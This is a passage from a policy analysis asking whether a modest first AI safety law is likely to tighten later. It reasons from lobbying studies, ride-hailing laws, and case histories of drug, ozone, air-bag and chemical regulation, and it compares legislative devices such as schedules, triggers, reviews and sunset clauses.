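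This may reflect a need that has been met rather than regulation fatigue. Land preservation referendums usually ask voters for money, and a town that has just bought the land it wanted has less reason to ask again. An AI safety plan doesn't meet the need for an audit in the same way. The tally also counts large and small purchases equally, so it can't show whether later measures were more ambitious.

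### What lobbying changes

Veto-player models predict that lobbyists can defend the status quo more easily than they can change it. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested such ideas on 98 issues before the US government between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed lobbyists chosen from disclosure records about what each had been working on, then followed those issues for up to four years. Their sample therefore covered ordinary lobbying, including disputes that newspapers hardly covered.

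Policy did not change on about six in ten issues. When it did, the change was more often large than small. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while the side with more allies among senior officials won considerably more often.

Money may still matter. Both sides of an issue often included rich and poor groups, so the difference in resources between the sides could be small. Baumgartner and his co-authors also point out that existing policy reflects earlier contests. If wealthy groups won those contests, they may now need only to defend what they have, and their past success won't appear in a comparison of spending and results over the next four years. A modest AI law that developers helped to weaken would be an example of such a policy.

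Developers have the advantage of defending the status quo whether they are resisting a first AI law or a stricter second one. Baumgartner and his co-authors didn't compare places with and without an earlier law, so we can't tell from the 98 issues they studied whether the second fight is harder for reformers than the first would have been.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates the effect of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national system of tradable emissions permits. The bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010.

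Meng and Rode first estimated what each listed company stood to gain or lose. An online prediction market let people bet on whether such a permit system would become law, so its prices gave a running estimate of the odds. Meng and Rode compared changes in those odds with changes in share prices. For example, if a company's shares tended to fall by 0.2% whenever the odds rose by 10 percentage points, investors seemed to expect the law to cost it about 2% of its value. They then combined these estimates with companies' lobbying spending to calculate how lobbying had changed the bill's chances.

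"The social cost of lobbying over climate policy" estimates that lobbying lowered the Waxman-Markey climate bill's probability of passage from 55% to 42%. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was more effective per dollar than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. This suggests that the new supporters of AI regulation whom optimists hope to create, such as auditors and evaluators, may have less influence than developers even when both groups spend the same amount.

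The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests, because it depends on how well traders judged the bill's chances and on a model of how spending turns into political success. Without lobbying, the bill would still have had an estimated 45% chance of failing, so lobbying alone can't explain its defeat. The study also covers only one large bill. It doesn't test whether passing a more modest federal permit system a few years earlier would have changed who lobbied or how well they did.

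### Ride-hailing laws and a young industry

Ride-hailing is a closer comparison for AI in one respect, because Uber and Lyft grew quickly in a market that existing rules didn't clearly cover. City governments responded with 130 bans between 2009 and 2019. The companies asked state legislatures for laws that would legalize their business and override local rules.

Wen, Walker and Yue (2024), in *By the People and for the People*, studied ride-hailing laws in the American states from 2012 to 2019, recording when each state legalised the service and how many of four safety rules it then applied. The companies opposed all four rules: more insurance than the industry had agreed to, fingerprint checks for drivers, an extra licence, and third-party vehicle inspections.

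The companies' two main tactics were hiring lobbyists and sending messages through their apps asking customers to petition legislators. Wen and colleagues compared states and years in which the companies used each tactic more or less, allowing for differences such as population, income, party control and protests by taxi drivers.

| Company tactic | Legalisation | Strictness of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
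| Asking customers to petition the state | More than four times as likely | More than 75% higher |
| Raising its share of the state's lobbyists by one standard deviation | Almost 50% more likely | About 20% lower |

(A standard deviation is a common measure of how much a quantity varies, here across states and years.)

Both tactics were associated with legalisation, but only petitions were also associated with stricter rules. Passengers wanted ride-hailing to be legal but also wanted safe drivers, so the allies the companies had recruited agreed with them on legalisation but not on safety rules. The link between petitions and strict rules was stronger where elections were more competitive and where newspapers had reported more on passenger safety. It appeared only when the app let customers write their own messages instead of limiting them to the company's text.

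Petitions were also associated with stricter rules among those that states passed after legalisation, which is evidence against the explanation that companies simply accepted strict rules in exchange for becoming legal. This is the study's closest evidence of tightening after a first law. It suggests that public attention can lead to stricter rules even after an industry has won the law it wanted. However, the first law here mainly allowed companies to operate, whereas a first AI safety law mainly imposes duties on them.

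Wen and colleagues make no causal claim. Ride-hailing companies may have asked customers for help in the states where they expected the hardest fight, so strict rules could follow petitions without being caused by them. To reduce this problem, the study used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilise customers. This method works only if those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing rules, and Wen and colleagues accept that laws on the two industries might be related. The number of signatures on a petition also did not predict either outcome, which counts against a theory that depends on legislators noticing how many voters care.

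The totals give less support to the view that rules tighten over time. By 2019, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing. Ten had the higher insurance requirement, five required fingerprint checks, ten required an extra licence and fourteen required third-party inspections. On average, each state had about 0.8 of the four rules. That figure might have risen with a few more years, but most states had opened their markets without adopting the protections that the companies opposed.

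Uber and Lyft also helped write the laws. In December 2014 they drafted a model bill with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies and state legislators together, and promoted it across the country. The state laws that followed had an average similarity to the model of 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity rose with the number of ride-hailing lobbyists, but the link was weaker where legislators had more staff and time, and it almost disappeared where the legislature had held public hearings on the subject. The hearings may not explain all of that difference, since they may be more common where legislators are already sceptical. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that officials depend less on the industry when they have their own sources of information, which a first AI law could provide.

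### What survival leaves unanswered

Freitas-Groff's study of referendums and the study of 98 issues in Washington both suggest that rules tend to stay unchanged once in force. If AI policy is like policy in general, a modest AI safety law that passes will probably last, but it may last because nobody revisits it.

Researchers don't yet know whether laws that last also grow stricter. To find out, they would need to compare places that barely passed a modest safety rule with places that barely rejected one, and measure the duties, coverage and penalties in both for years afterwards. Gill and colleagues come closest, but they counted land referendums rather than measuring how strict the rules were. The same design would be harder to apply to AI bills, because most of them go through legislatures. Party leaders often count votes before they schedule one, so a bill that passes by a single vote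 may have had a much safer majority than the result implies, and whether a close bill passed or failed would no longer be nearly random.

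## Case histories from other regulated industries

Histories of single industries can trace a weak rule as it becomes strict, which most statistical studies can't do. For each case, it is useful to know how weak the first rule was, who opposed strengthening it, whether it tightened or stalled, and why. US drug law, the international treaty on the ozone layer and US rules on air bags all tightened. US limits on workplace chemicals stalled, and the main US law on industrial chemicals stalled for forty years.

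### US drug law

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly regulated labels. Manufacturers had to disclose certain dangerous ingredients in medicines, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine, and could not lie about a medicine's contents. They did not have to test a drug or get permission to sell it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud, which was hard to do if the seller said he believed in his cure.

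In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 act, helped draft a replacement. They also put together an exhibit of harmful products that the existing law allowed. Makers of patent medicines and newspapers that depended on their advertising fought the bill, and it stalled for five years.

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drug could normally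 go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

The next major change came in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. His bill would have weakened drug patents and required companies to show that their drugs worked. The industry opposed much of it, and by early summer 1962 other senators had removed or softened many of its provisions. In July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a stronger bill that October, though without Kefauver's patent provisions. It required companies to prove efficacy with controlled studies, and a drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had failed to object in time.

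Thalidomide was unsafe, but the main new duty Congress imposed on drug companies was to show that their drugs worked. The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, apart from samples that the company had given to doctors. The disaster created a demand for action when Kefauver had a bill ready, even though it hadn't exposed the gap that Congress then closed.

This history gives some support to the view that regulation tightens over time. The officials who enforced the 1906 act learned what it could not do and helped write its successor, which later gave Kelsey the power to hold up thalidomide. But expertise alone did not pass the 1938 or 1962 bills, and both were in trouble until a disaster occurred. Progress was also slow, with 32 years between the first law and the second and 24 more before the third.

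In 1962, Congress also applied the efficacy requirement to drugs already on sale under the 1938 law, a choice that matters for the comparison with chemicals. Companies that had profited under the older rule therefore had to meet the new one. The review that followed ran into the 1980s and found more than 1,000 products ineffective.

Drug law has not become stricter in every respect since then. In 1992, for example, the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases based on early indicators, such as a shrinking tumour, provided the company carried out further studies afterwards.

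### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They break down the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The first international agreement on the problem, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed governments to cooperate on research but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three fire-fighting chemicals called halons. Developing countries got ten extra years.

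CFC producers had opposed controls since chemists warned about the chemicals in 1974, but American producers changed their position before European ones did. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American companies feared that Congress would impose further restrictions that their foreign competitors would not face. In 1986 their main lobby group endorsed international limits. Several European governments, including Britain's and France's, were still resisting deep cuts when the limits were being negotiated.

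The treaty tightened within three years. In 1990 its members agreed to end the use of the listed CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They also added other chemicals. The most recent large addition, in 2016, was hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

Part of the speed came from the treaty's *adjustment procedure*. An ordinary amendment to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, so every country's own veto players can keep it out of a stricter commitment. The Protocol's members can change the size and timing of cuts without ratification if the chemical is already on the list. The procedure has four steps:

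1. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science and on the cost and availability of substitutes.
2. A member proposes a deeper or earlier cut, and the members try to reach consensus on it.
3. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every member six months after formal notice.

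Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify. In practice, governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the power to outvote a reluctant member has mattered only as a threat, if at all.

The procedure would have achieved little without a replacement for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, cut the work back around 1980 when further American regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Firms in Gersbach and Glazer's model behave similarly, not investing in compliance when they doubt a rule will arrive. The 1987 agreement was weak, but it made clear that the market for CFCs would shrink and that a more expensive substitute would find buyers. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company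 with a substitute to sell has less to fear from an earlier deadline, and may gain from it if its rivals are behind.

Substitutes can also create new opponents of tighter rules. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do, were among the first replacements. Producers and users who had just invested in HCFCs wanted time to recover their money, and the 1992 agreement gave industrial countries until 2030 to finish phasing them out.

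The first treaty's contribution is uncertain because the science was changing at the same time. British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the measurements that tied it firmly to CFCs became available only after governments had signed the Protocol. Governments might have agreed on a phase-out by 1990 even without the 1987 treaty. But they would have had to negotiate everything then, including how to help developing countries and how to prevent free riding, which the Protocol addressed by barring members from trading the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. The existing treaty probably saved them several years.

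### Air bags and the insurers

The first federal standard on protecting people in car crashes, issued in 1967, required only seat belts, which few people wore. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed *passive restraints*, which work without any action by the driver or passenger, either air bags or belts that fasten automatically when the door closes. The policy then changed direction often. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court's opinion on the standard, counted about 60 official notices by 1983.

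| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The department requires passive restraints in the front seats of cars built after August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress gives itself a veto over any standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it, starting with large cars in model year 1982 |
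| 1981 | The Reagan administration delays it and then repeals it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the repeal arbitrary |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores the requirement, with an escape clause |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags in all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s |

Carmakers objected mainly to the cost, and two of the setbacks grew out of options they had asked for. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004) report in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that Ford petitioned in 1970 to use an "ignition interlock", which stops a car from starting until the driver has fastened the belt, instead of air bags. The 1972 standard allowed this for an interim period, and most manufacturers chose it. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. In 1974 Congress banned the requirement and added its veto. When Coleman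 suspended the passive-restraint rule two years later, he accepted that the technology was feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, probably because of how drivers had reacted to the interlock. If so, a weaker measure had made the stronger one harder to adopt, through a mechanism that neither the veto-player models nor the lobbying models include.

The second setback concerned automatic belts. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, expected manufacturers to put air bags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use the belts in about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, a design that one manufacturer had earlier persuaded NHTSA to allow. NHTSA then reasoned that people would detach them, so the standard might save few lives and wasn't worth the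 $1 billion it would cost. In Gersbach and Glazer's model, firms defeat a rule by making it too expensive to comply with. Here manufacturers made the rule look useless by choosing a cheap way to comply, although they may only have wanted to save money.

State Farm, a large car insurer, and a trade association of insurers sued. The Supreme Court told NHTSA that if detachable belts did not work, the logical response was to require air bags, which the agency had not considered. All nine justices agreed on that point, though four thought NHTSA had adequately justified dropping the detachable belts. Justice White also wrote that an agency must give fuller reasons for revoking a rule than for declining to make one. Supporters of air bags could therefore defend the 1977 standard in court before it had applied to any car, even though they could not have forced the agency to adopt one.

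*Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) draws on earlier work by Kneuper and Yandle to explain why insurers would spend money promoting air bags. Air bags prevent the most severe injuries, for which juries can award very large and unpredictable sums. In exchange, insurers pay for more replacement air bags, a cost they can forecast. Insurers also set premiums in advance, so they keep some of the savings when accidents become less harmful before a policy comes up for renewal. They are also rich, few in number and always dealing with regulators, qualities that make carmakers effective lobbyists too.

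The insurers' role is one of the examples Wansley uses for a broader strategy. He argues that reformers who can't pass a strict rule should pass a law that enriches or creates a group with a financial interest in the strict rule, and let that group lobby for it. The obvious objection is that an industry strong enough to block the rule could also block the law that builds up its future opponent. Wansley gives three reasons why it may not:

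- Managers, shareholders and lobbyists often leave before a distant threat arrives, so they have little reason to spend money on stopping it.
- An industry that dominates Congress may be weak in particular states, where a rival can grow until it is ready to compete nationally.
- Legislators find it easier to subsidise an industry's competitors than to tax the industry, and firms fight harder against their own losses than against other people's gains.

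His clearest illustration of all three is Californian climate policy, where tax credits for renewable energy came decades before binding limits. The air-bag history fits less well. Wansley introduces it as a case in which legislation changed the balance among interest groups, but he credits the insurers' lobbying and lawsuits and does not identify a law that gave them their motive. The nearest candidate in his article is state laws requiring drivers to buy insurance, which insurers had opposed for decades. These laws gave insurers more customers whose injuries they would have to pay for, but he doesn't show that this led to the campaign for air bags. The episode does support the narrower claim that a wealthy industry outside the regulated one can keep a strict rule alive for years if it profits from the result.

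Dole's 1984 rule phased in passive restraints over four model years, from 10% of 1987 cars to all 1990 cars. She promised to withdraw it if states with two-thirds of the US population required people to wear seat belts by April 1989. Fox News' *In last 20 years air bags save 15000 lives* reports that the car industry still opposed the rule because of the cost. But her promise gave carmakers a reason to lobby states for seat-belt laws. Their lobbying helped to pass these laws in many states, but too few to meet Dole's condition, so the passive-restraint rule stayed in force.

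Competition drove much of the remaining spread of air bags. Dole's rule gave extra credit for them, and Chrysler and then Ford began to advertise them. The three big Detroit companies sold a little over 400,000 cars with air bags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In the 1990 model year, a third of the cars that American companies sold at home had air bags, compared with 6% of Japanese cars, so American companies could use air bags to stand out from Japanese competitors. Costs fell as production grew. The share of car buyers who ranked safety as the most important feature rose from less than 10% in surveys from the 1980s to about a third in the 1990s.

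Abeles and colleagues describe widespread adoption of air bags as almost certain by the time Congress acted in 1991. The mandate therefore confirmed a change already under way, at least for cars. It's hard to say how much of that change was due to regulation. The 1984 rule forced carmakers to install some kind of automatic restraint, and air bags on the road made buyers think about safety, but buyers who cared about safety also made air bags profitable.

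### US workplace chemical limits

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and, for a short period, let it adopt existing safety standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971 OSHA used this power to set hundreds of *permissible exposure limits*, which cap the concentration of a chemical in the air workers breathe. Most came from a 1968 list published by a private association of industrial hygienists. This first step was broad and reasonably strict for its time, but it became weak because the limits stayed the same while researchers found harm at lower and lower concentrations.

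OSHA first tried to update its exposure limits one substance at a time, and by 1989 it had issued 24 single-substance standards. It then tried to set or revise limits for 428 substances at once. The rule lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA 1993). Some companies and trade groups challenged limits they considered too strict, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged others as too lax.

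In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down OSHA's whole update of its chemical exposure limits, including the many limits that nobody had contested. ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a summary of the decision, explains that the evidence on record did not support the new limits because OSHA had failed to show that workers faced a significant risk under the old ones. The Supreme Court had set that test in a 1980 case about benzene. OSHA also had to show that industry could meet each new limit, technically and economically. It therefore had to make a full case for each chemical before it could replace limits that it had adopted in 1971 without making any case for them.

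The update was also easy to undo because employers had not yet made their largest investments. Under the 1989 rule, they could at first meet the new limits with any reasonable combination of methods. They did not have to install engineering controls, such as better ventilation, until the end of 1993 (OSHA 1993), and by then OSHA had restored the 1971 limits. Few firms stood to lose anything they had built when the rule disappeared, which is the reverse of the situation in Dewatripont and Roland's argument about gradual reform.

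David Michaels, who led OSHA under President Obama, called many of the agency's exposure limits "dangerously out of date" in ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*. He said the agency had set or updated limits for about 30 chemicals since 1971. At that rate, OSHA would need about 500 years to make the 377 changes it attempted in 1989.

OSHA has tried to work around the problem by publishing a list of stricter "recommended" limits on its website, which employers may ignore. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objected even to this, arguing in *OSHA Circumvents Rulemaking by Implementing “Recommended” Air Contaminant Exposure Limits* that the agency was avoiding the proper procedure. OSHA (2014) asked for comments on simpler ways to assess risk so that it could update limits for many chemicals, but no bulk update followed. It did issue much stricter limits for silica in 2016 and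 beryllium in 2017, each after many years of work. In July 2025, when most of the 1971 limits still applied, it proposed to loosen the respirator requirements in several of its single-chemical standards.

The stall may have other causes besides the burden of proof. OSHA has a small staff and many other hazards to deal with, and several administrations gave new limits a low priority. The law also sets no date for reviewing old limits, whereas the Clean Air Act requires regular reviews of air-quality standards. Ignorance can't explain the stall, because California, which runs its own workplace safety programme with federal approval, has lowered many limits that remain at their 1971 levels elsewhere.

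### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial and consumer chemicals other than drugs, food additives and pesticides. It required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and the company could go ahead if the agency did not act. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without review.

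The EPA could restrict an existing chemical if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. It also needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order a company to test a chemical. If nobody had studied the chemical, the tests were often supposed to provide that evidence.

Asbestos was the main test of these powers. It causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, and few substances are better documented as deadly. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule, issued in 1989, that banned almost all asbestos products. Asbestos companies challenged it, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The ruling left the agency little hope of banning other substances, and it did not attempt another ban on an existing chemical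 under that part of the act until Congress rewrote the law.

Chemical manufacturers had little reason to want change for most of this period. The EPA could rarely restrict their existing products, which had an advantage over new ones because new ones faced at least some review. This resembles Hellman's partial reform equilibrium, in which those who benefit from a half-finished system want to keep it that way.

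The chemical industry's position on federal regulation shifted mostly because of regulation elsewhere. In 2006 the European Union adopted a law that required companies to supply safety data on the chemicals they sold. American states began to restrict particular substances, such as flame retardants and a chemical in babies' bottles, and large retailers made their own lists of ingredients to avoid. By 2009 the main chemical trade association was calling for a stronger federal law. Congress passed one in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" test, ordered the EPA to review existing chemicals on a schedule, and required the agency to decide on a new chemical before a company could sell it.

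In return, the industry got limits on what states could do. States kept their existing restrictions, but new ones generally can't overlap with the EPA's decisions on the same risks, and states must sometimes hold off while the agency reviews a chemical. Preemption was thus part of a deal that produced a stricter rule, although the AI Now Institute fears it as a way to lock in weak ones. The states could demand a stricter rule in exchange because the 1976 act had left them considerable room to regulate.

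In 2024 the EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, though it gave some users up to 12 years to stop. The new law's effects could still be reversed. In June 2025 the agency told a court that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, a change that critics expect to lead to fewer restrictions. In January 2026 House Republicans published a draft bill that would ease several of the 2016 requirements. The EPA's authority to charge companies fees for its reviews was due to expire in September 2026, which gave them an occasion to reopen the law.

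### What the cases have in common

| Case | First rule | Main opponents of a stricter one | Later course | What moved or blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Honest labels, 1906 | Patent-medicine makers, later drug companies | Safety evidence, 1938; proof of efficacy, 1962 | Two disasters, with bills already drafted |
| Ozone | Halve use of five CFCs, 1987 | Chemical producers, some European governments | Phase-out agreed in 1990, brought forward in 1992 | New science, substitutes, a simple way to adjust cuts |
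| Air bags | Seat belts, 1967 | Carmakers | Repeated reversals, then a mandate in 1991 | Insurers, a court, falling costs, buyers |
| Workplace chemicals | Hundreds of limits, 1971 | Affected industries | Bulk update failed; most limits unchanged | A separate burden of proof for each chemical |
| Industrial chemicals | Notice for new chemicals, none for existing ones, 1976 | Chemical and asbestos companies | Stalled until a rewrite in 2016 | The "least burdensome" test; later, state and European rules |

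The clearest difference between the chemical cases and modern drug law is who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must provide adequate evidence before it can sell a drug, whereas the EPA and OSHA needed adequate evidence to restrict a chemical, which otherwise stayed in use. An agency that bears the burden can lose through delay alone, and the companies hold much of the information that regulators need.

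Who carries the burden of proof can't fully explain why some rules tightened. The government carried it under the 1906 drug law too, and the later tightening consisted of moving it to the companies. NHTSA also had to justify its air bag standards, and it eventually succeeded. The burden slows each step a regulator takes, but legislators can still remove it if they have a reason to.

A disaster can supply that reason if people can see it and connect it to its cause. More than 100 deaths from one medicine within a few weeks changed drug law. Workplace chemicals have killed far more people, but the cancers they cause appear decades after exposure, and doctors can seldom tell which chemical caused a given case. Cars killed 46,300 Americans in 1982 without provoking the same reaction, perhaps because the deaths were so familiar. An AI model that helped someone carry out a biological attack would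 probably attract attention as the medicine deaths did, provided investigators could trace the model's role. A gradual rise in AI-enabled fraud might attract as little attention as the cancers.

In these histories, the availability of substitutes is hard to separate from the presence of firms that gain from strict rules, because those firms often sold the substitutes. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and Chrysler could advertise its air bags. In AI the nearest equivalent would be a developer whose methods make its models measurably safer and whose rivals would need years to catch up. Insurers might play the role they played with air bags if they came to cover large AI losses, but only for losses they can price. Wansley also warns that such allies want whatever enlarges their own market. Corn growers and ethanol producers won laws in 2005 and 2007 that put more ethanol in American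 petrol, which did little for the environment and may have harmed it. A company that sells one kind of AI test could similarly lobby to make that test compulsory, whether or not it detects the dangers that matter.

These cases do not show how often gradual regulation tightens. Historians and lawyers have written a lot about the three well-known cases that tightened, but laws that nobody revisits seldom get a history, so a count of every modest safety law passed in the same decades might look very different. Scholars who set out to show that reform is possible, as Wansley did, also have a reason to pick successes. Four of the cases are American. Whether a law counts as stalled also depends on the date, since the Toxic Substances Control Act was a clear example of a stall in 2015 and of late tightening a year later.

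The cases are better evidence of how long tightening can take when it does happen. Congress took 32 years to go from regulating drug labels to requiring evidence of safety, and 40 years to rewrite the chemicals act. The air-bag mandate came 24 years after the seat-belt standard. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took only three years to tighten it. The science was unusually alarming and a small number of producers could make substitutes, so the treaty's design alone can't explain its speed. But it was also the only one of the five regimes whose founders agreed from the start on a quick way to deepen the initial cuts.

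## Schedules, triggers and reviews that commit lawmakers to tighten

The countries in the Montreal Protocol could deepen their cuts without ratifying a new treaty, but they still had to agree on each cut. A legislature can instead write a stricter rule into the first law, so that it takes effect later unless someone stops it. Reformers normally have to persuade every veto player to tighten a law, but once the stricter rule has been enacted, its opponents have to persuade every veto player to stop it, so any one veto player can preserve it.

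### How a schedule changes who needs agreement

On the scale from 0 to 10, the reformer wants 9 and the governor wants 4. If the first law sets 3 with no scheduled increase, the reformer can later raise it to 5 at most. But the first law could set 3 now and 6 in year five. The governor would sign that law because it puts policy 1 point from her ideal at first and 2 points from it later, while with no law policy would stay at 0, which is 4 points from her ideal in both periods.

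In year five the governor prefers 4 to 6, so she asks the legislature to cancel the scheduled increase. If the reformer still controls a chamber that must consent, the reformer refuses, because she wants 9 and anything below 6 is further from it. The law then rises to 6, one point higher than the reformer could have won by seeking a second law later.

The governor might even have signed a steeper schedule. If she weights the two periods equally, the distances add up to 8 with no law but only 6 with a law at 3 followed by 9. A governor who expects to leave office before year five may care even less about the second number.

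The reformer would do better to get 8 at once, if the governor would sign it and firms could comply. A schedule is useful when firms can't comply yet, for example because nobody is qualified to carry out the audits.

The schedule can also backfire if the reformer loses her veto. If an opponent who wants 0 takes over her power to propose laws, the governor, who still wants 4, will accept anything from 2 upwards in place of the scheduled 6, so the opponent gets 2. If the law had stood at 3 with no schedule, the governor would have accepted nothing lower than 3. Buisseret and Bernhardt found the same overshoot for strict first laws. Schedules are therefore safest where reformers can expect to keep at least one veto, as in the US Senate if 41 senators will usually block a repeal. They offer little protection in a state where opponents of regulation may win both chambers and the governorship.

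Drift, the gradual loss of protection from a rule that stays the same, makes a scheduled tightening easier to defend. If a law with a strictness of 6 protects people in year five only as well as a 4 did when the law passed, a governor who wanted the protection of a 4 still has it and has no reason to block the later step.

### Five devices and who can undo them

| Device | What happens if lawmakers do nothing | Who can undo it |
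|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule | A stricter duty starts on a set date | The legislature, by passing a new law |
| Automatic trigger | A stricter duty starts when a specified event occurs | The legislature, or whoever decides whether the event has occurred |
| Compulsory review | An agency must reconsider the rule, and people can sue if it doesn't | The legislature; the agency can also delay or decide to change nothing |
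| Delegation to an agency | The agency can tighten the rule without a new law | Later agency heads, courts or the legislature |
| Sunset clause | All or part of the law lapses | The legislature, by renewing it, if every veto player agrees |

*Dated schedules* often slip. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% by the middle of the decade. The EPA and then Congress postponed the deadlines, and Congress also weakened the nitrogen oxide target. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect five or six years late. The schedule still forced carmakers to keep asking for more time, even though it didn't bind Congress. The European Union has already postponed duties in its AI Act, and the audits Illinois has scheduled for 2028 are not yet due.

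*Automatic triggers*, which bring a backup rule into force if another rule falls, can discourage attacks on that other rule. Michigan had a mercury rule for power plants that would apply only if the federal one fell (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022, *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*). A Michigan power company therefore had less to gain from defeating the federal rule. A state could likewise write an AI law that would take effect if Congress repealed a federal one.

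Triggers fail when everyone whose agreement is needed to change the law dislikes the result. A 1997 law used a spending formula to adjust the fees doctors receive from Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans. Congress overrode the formula's cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then repealed the formula in 2015.

*Delegation* lets an agency tighten a rule without going back to the legislature, which is why Callander favours it for AI. But Congress can leave an agency so much to settle that the requirement takes effect late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later.

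The default also matters when an agency misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposal to make developers submit new models to a federal testing centre before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A staff shortage would therefore loosen the rule without a vote. American drug law had a similar default until 1962.

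*Sunset clauses* can help either side, depending on what lapses. If a law at 3 expires and policy returns to 0, a governor who wants 4 will again accept anything up to 8, so the reformer regains the bargaining power she lost when the modest law passed. But an opponent with a veto can block renewal and let the law expire. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Reformers would run less risk by attaching the sunset to the parts of a law that favour industry, such as an exemption or the preemption of state laws, and making the safety duties permanent.

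### Air-quality reviews in the United States

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its national limits for common air pollutants every five years, starting by the end of 1980, and to revise them where appropriate. Anyone can sue the agency for missing a deadline. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them.

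The table shows the EPA's decisions on its health-based limits since 1980.

| Pollutant | Tightened | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 1997, 2006, 2012, 2024 | 2020 |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 1985, 1996, 2018 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 1996, 2019 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 |
| Carbon monoxide | Never | 1985, 1994, 2011 |

By this count, the EPA tightened a limit ten times and left one unchanged twelve times. The table omits a 1987 decision that switched the particle limits to smaller particles, which makes the old and new limits hard to compare. The EPA did not raise any pollutant's main limit in this period, although it had loosened the ozone limit in 1979 and it dropped an annual limit for larger particles in 2006.

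The EPA usually missed its deadlines. It was due to complete 60 reviews by the end of 2025, ten for each of six pollutants, but completed about 22. Only two of its decisions, on ozone in 1997 and on particles in 2024, came within five years of the previous decision on the same pollutant.

Lawsuits forced some of the reviews. An environmental group in Missouri sued the EPA, which had not changed its lead limit since 1978, and in 2005 a court ordered the agency to finish a review by 2008. The agency then cut the limit by 90%. The court could order a decision but not a stricter limit, so the tightening also depended on evidence that lead harms children at lower levels than scientists had thought.

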